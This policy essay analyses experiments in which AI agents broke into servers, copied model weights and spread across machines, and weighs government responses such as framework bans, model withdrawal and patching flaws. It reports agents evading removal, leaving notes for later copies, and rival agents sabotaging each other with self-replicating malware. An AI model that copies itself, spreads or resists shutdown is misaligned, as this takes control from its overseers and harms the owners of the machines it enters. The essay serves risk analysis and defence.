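Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, as did Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model. The Qwen model copied itself, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

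These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. The lower figure better indicates what a casual user of GPT-5.4 could do. Refusals offer less protection with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safety training.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to computers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw on each machine. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and did not intervene again until they ended the test. This single successful chain is good evidence that agents can spread this way, but it gives little indication of how often they would fail.

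The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defenses a real company would normally have, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. On the open internet, agents would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle.

Weaker hardware may eventually be enough. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices. In one, a model ran across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), so writing 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

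In a separate test with eight simulated devices, a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) quotes Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed." Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, the agents had orders to spread, and the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman had already called their results an upper bound and written that no full rogue replicator exists yet. Kurtzer is right that a test on machines without a login can't show whether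 agents could break into machines that require one. Palisade's agents did have to break in, so its experiment provides some evidence on that question.

Neither experiment tested whether copies could find enough victims on the internet or survive attempts to remove them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, makes a similar criticism of two earlier studies and calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. According to Wiblin, METR found in May that models were too bad at key parts of a rogue deployment inside an AI company to do meaningful damage yet. Developers have since released stronger models.

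Outside experts said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that it was too soon to panic about Palisade's results. One of them, Casanova-Mazet, thought the new and important finding was how fast the success rates had risen.

All these experiments measured whether agents could spread when told to. There is less evidence that they would try without being told. Air and colleagues report that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although success in its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* that rival Claude agents sabotaged each other and escalated to self-replicating malware in a controlled test at Anthropic, under more provocative conditions. A person might also start an outbreak by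 releasing agents on purpose, even if the agents had no inclination to spread on their own.

### Why partial measures can work

An outbreak grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down:

new copies per copy = attempts before shutdown × chance that each attempt succeeds

A copy that succeeds in 6% of its attempts needs about 17 attempts to replace itself, and one that succeeds in 33% needs about three. In Palisade's tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would leave time for hundreds of attempts if the copy could find that many targets.

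A measure can end an outbreak without stopping every attempt at copying. Suppose there are 100 copies and each makes 1.5 new ones on average before shutdown. The tenth generation would have about 5,800 copies. A measure that reduced copying by 20% would cut that to about 620, still more than at the start. With a 40% reduction, the tenth generation would have about 35 copies and the outbreak would be dying out.

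This is a reason not to dismiss a narrow ban just because some agents could get around it. But the reduction has to last after the agents switch to a substitute. If another tool works equally well, the ban doesn't change the growth rate, however strictly the government enforces it.

### Five measures

The table compares five possible responses on the same four questions. The answers are judgments based on the experiments, since nobody has tried any of these measures in an outbreak.

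| Measure | Would it have stopped this outbreak? | Could the next one do without the banned thing? | Who bears the cost? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named agent framework | Probably not, unless the framework depends on a service its maker can switch off | Yes, cheaply | Programmers and security staff who use it | Only when officials decide to lift it |
| Withdrawal of one model | Yes, if the agents run on the developer's servers; no, if they carry the weights | Yes, if another model is good enough | The model's customers | After a repair or review |
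| Limits on agents' internet access | Yes, if they were in place where it began | Only by starting somewhere without limits | Developers and users of agents | When operators can monitor agents well enough |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Only if it relied on rented computers | Yes, with stolen computers or a human accomplice | Cloud companies and their customers | Probably never, so it needs regular review |
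| Fixing the flaws used to spread | Yes, if the repairs came before the agents | Yes, if it finds other flaws | Software makers and device owners | The repair is permanent |

Agents made working copies with all three frameworks Palisade used, two public programs and a simple tool of its own, so no one framework was essential. Because the researchers did not run the same model with all three, the results do not show how much an agent loses by switching. An agent able to break into a server could probably write a basic replacement, though Palisade did not test this.

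A ban on a named framework would be harder to enforce than the shoe rule. The TSA could enforce that rule because passengers had to pass its officers and X-ray machines, but a copy on a hijacked computer already has its framework and passes no checkpoint where it could be detected. The people most likely to obey the ban are lawful users, including security staff who use agents to look for intruders.

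Withdrawing the model could stop the agents within hours if they depend on a company's servers. Anthropic showed how quickly a developer can do this when it disabled two models in June. But most of Palisade's copies carried the full weights and needed nothing from outside. In a few runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public site. Removing the model from that site would have blocked those downloads, but not direct copying between machines.

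Officials might also withdraw the wrong model. Claude broke into Palisade's servers and installed a Qwen model there, so the model left running was not the one that had broken in. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the president on a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and it identifies attribution as a key need. Withdrawing a hosted model is a useful way to stop it in an emergency, but withdrawing an open-weight model is closer to the airport shoe rule, because people who have already downloaded the model can keep running it.

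Limits on internet access resemble the cockpit door, because they work whichever framework or model an agent uses and whichever flaw it exploits. Cross reports that outside commentators also advise companies to restrict which agents can write to files or send data out. Those restrictions should slow the spread of the self-copying instructions that OpenAI found.

Like the door, the limits protect only the places that have them, and people have reasons to keep lifting them, because much of an agent's value comes from using the internet. A copy that reaches a computer without limits can use that computer's connection.

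**Identity checks** are most like the document check at an airport. They could slow an outbreak whatever framework it used, and they target obtaining computing power, which agents already do fairly well. AISI found in 2025 that models were good at this, including navigating cloud providers' websites, but worse at copying themselves onto the machines and staying there. The checks would not stop agents from using a stolen server or a television box, and a human accomplice could pass them.

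Some people who have debated the risk think it would be fairly easy to stop a rogue agent from paying for computing power, while others doubt that anyone could police all the rentals. Palisade's results support the doubters, because its smaller models needed only one high-end chip.

Fixing one security flaw is narrow in the same way as the shoe rule, and Palisade's agents used a different flaw on every machine in the chain. But a fix works without anyone having to obey it, and it also keeps out human criminals. It is more like the modification made after D. B. Cooper's jump to keep airliners' rear doors shut in flight, which placed no burden on travelers once it was installed.

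*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes much of cyberdefense as finding and patching weaknesses at least as soon as attackers find them. Quickly and routinely patching all kinds of software is similar to reinforcing the cockpit door, because it doesn't depend on guessing which flaw the next agent will use. The weak point of this approach is old or cheap equipment that nobody updates.

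A measure can also be too broad. Michael Vermeer of RAND explored what the United States could do alone against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. His options included shutting down the global internet and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Either would affect agents built on any framework, but it would also affect hospitals, banks and the people trying to repair the damage.

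### How agents differ from terrorists

Much of the case for airport checkpoints is that they deter attackers, but the threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. The law can still deter the people who build or release agents. Developers can also train a model to refuse, an option governments do not have with terrorists, but the effect is unreliable. The largest Qwen model refused 62% of the time in Palisade's first set of runs and never in the second.

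An agent also loses much less by failing. A bomber who fails usually ends up dead or in prison, while a copy of an agent that fails to enter one server can try another. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, twelve independent attempts have a 52% chance of producing at least one new copy (1 − 0.94¹²).

Terrorist groups often lose their most skilled members and have to train new ones. A copied agent starts with all of the original's ability and may improve on it. Nolan reports that in Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

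The similarity between copies could help defenders too, since a weakness in one is likely to exist in the others, unlike with members of a terrorist group. But Palisade's copies transferred the weights in several ways and set up their new machines differently, which would make it harder to write one rule that detects them all.

These differences mostly make a tool ban look worse than an airport's ban on an object. An agent can easily switch to another tool and try again immediately, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it.

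### The case for a temporary ban

The best argument for a ban is that the outbreak is still going on, as the liquid plot might have been when the TSA first banned all liquids. Officials who know which tool the running copies use can ban that tool without guessing the next attacker's method. If the tool relies on a central service, its maker could stop the copies by switching that service off.

The first agents to spread may also be barely able to do so. Zhou and Freeman's small models failed when they had to combine steps, and Air and colleagues expect better frameworks to raise success rates. A weak agent that lost a good framework might therefore produce fewer than one new copy per existing copy, on average. This is plausible, but no experiment has taken a framework away from a spreading agent. The ban would also have to remove the framework from copies that already have it, or at least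 stop them from passing it on.

A ban could be valuable even if it slowed an outbreak only temporarily. Anthropic's researchers expect an outbreak on household devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would grow about 25-fold in two weeks. If a ban lengthened the doubling time to six days, it would grow only about fivefold, leaving far fewer machines to clean. By then, companies might have repaired the flaws, and the government could drop the ban.

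A ban might also stop imitators, since someone with little skill might release agents by following a published example. Kip Hawley's argument for blocking known methods therefore applies here, at least for a while. But it is weaker than at airports, because an unskilled person can ask a model to adapt the software, while someone who could only copy Reid's bomb had no such help.

A short ban is therefore defensible if investigators have evidence that the agents depend on the tool. Without that evidence, the government would burden lawful users in the hope that the agents can't do what Palisade's agents did with three different frameworks.

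### Warning shots and the wrong response

People who worry about AI have long debated whether a limited disaster, which they call a warning shot, would lead governments to act more sensibly. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, doubted it. Not long after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, he wrote that he did not think the responses to COVID and 9/11 showed the world suddenly becoming saner.

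Bensinger guessed that a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making things much worse and a 3% chance of making them much better. A major effect would therefore be bad four times out of five (12 ÷ 15). He stressed that the numbers were very unreliable. They concern humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI, a much larger question than whether a tool ban would contain an outbreak.

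His reasons are more useful than the numbers. Frightened people make poor decisions about complicated problems, and rules adopted in a panic can be hard to remove. The strictest rules might also come from the places that are already most careful, so they would slow cautious researchers more than reckless ones. The lighter ban and the liquid limit support his point about removal. A framework ban would also burden the cautious more than the reckless, because developers and security staff would obey it and a person releasing agents would not.

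*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a disaster caused by a weak AI may distract from more powerful ones. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might argue that they should build better AI to defend against the next pandemic. The supplement also cites COVID, which had not led to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous by August 2025, although scientists were still debating whether a lab leak had caused the pandemic.

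A warning shot is more likely to help if it comes early enough for governments to act and is sudden and shocking enough to get their attention. It also helps if people recognize that AI was responsible and conclude that its developers need more restraint, not more money, and if a workable policy is ready, with people in a position to promote it.

A slow outbreak on television boxes might fail most of these conditions. It could look like ordinary malware for weeks, and the public might blame the cheap devices. A fast outbreak in data centers would get more attention, but people might learn the framework's name before anyone understood why the agents had spread. Sourbut warns that people who confuse different kinds of rogue AI activity may overreact in some ways and underreact in others. A ban on the framework could do both, burdening its lawful users while leaving the flaws unfixed.

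Some writers reject the premise that governments need a disaster before they will act. They point out that governments recognized the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. A disaster that could kill everyone would also threaten the politicians who waited for it. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it does not show that politicians will recognize the danger in time.

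### Deciding before an outbreak

*Will there be warning shots?* recommends preparing now, because governments in a crisis tend to use plans that already exist. Its example is the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials had wanted to remove the Iraqi government before 9/11, and the attacks gave them an excuse, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. It expresses the hope that prepared politicians could similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

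The Iraq war is an awkward model for good preparation because it shows that a plan can win political support by being ready, even if it doesn't address the cause of the disaster. A prepared ban on superintelligence might be justified for other reasons, but it would not remove copies of a small open-weight model from people's televisions. Plans for an outbreak need to address how agents spread, whatever governments decide about more advanced AI.

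The supplement suggests a better example from aviation itself. The FAA investigates plane crashes in great detail and uses the findings to prevent others. When an AI misbehaves, the supplement argues, companies usually retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside the model. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a step toward the aviation approach, though a broken part is easier to examine than the reasons for a model's behavior.

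A rule prepared in advance may not last. Anthropic's safety policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. Both companies loosened their rules while models were getting better at replication tests.

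An emergency law could let a government suspend a tool for 30 days and require new evidence for any extension. Investigators could get the best evidence by running a captured copy of the agent on isolated machines, without the suspected tool, to see whether it still spread. If it soon spread using a substitute, officials would have grounds to lift the ban and focus on repairing flaws and finding the remaining copies.
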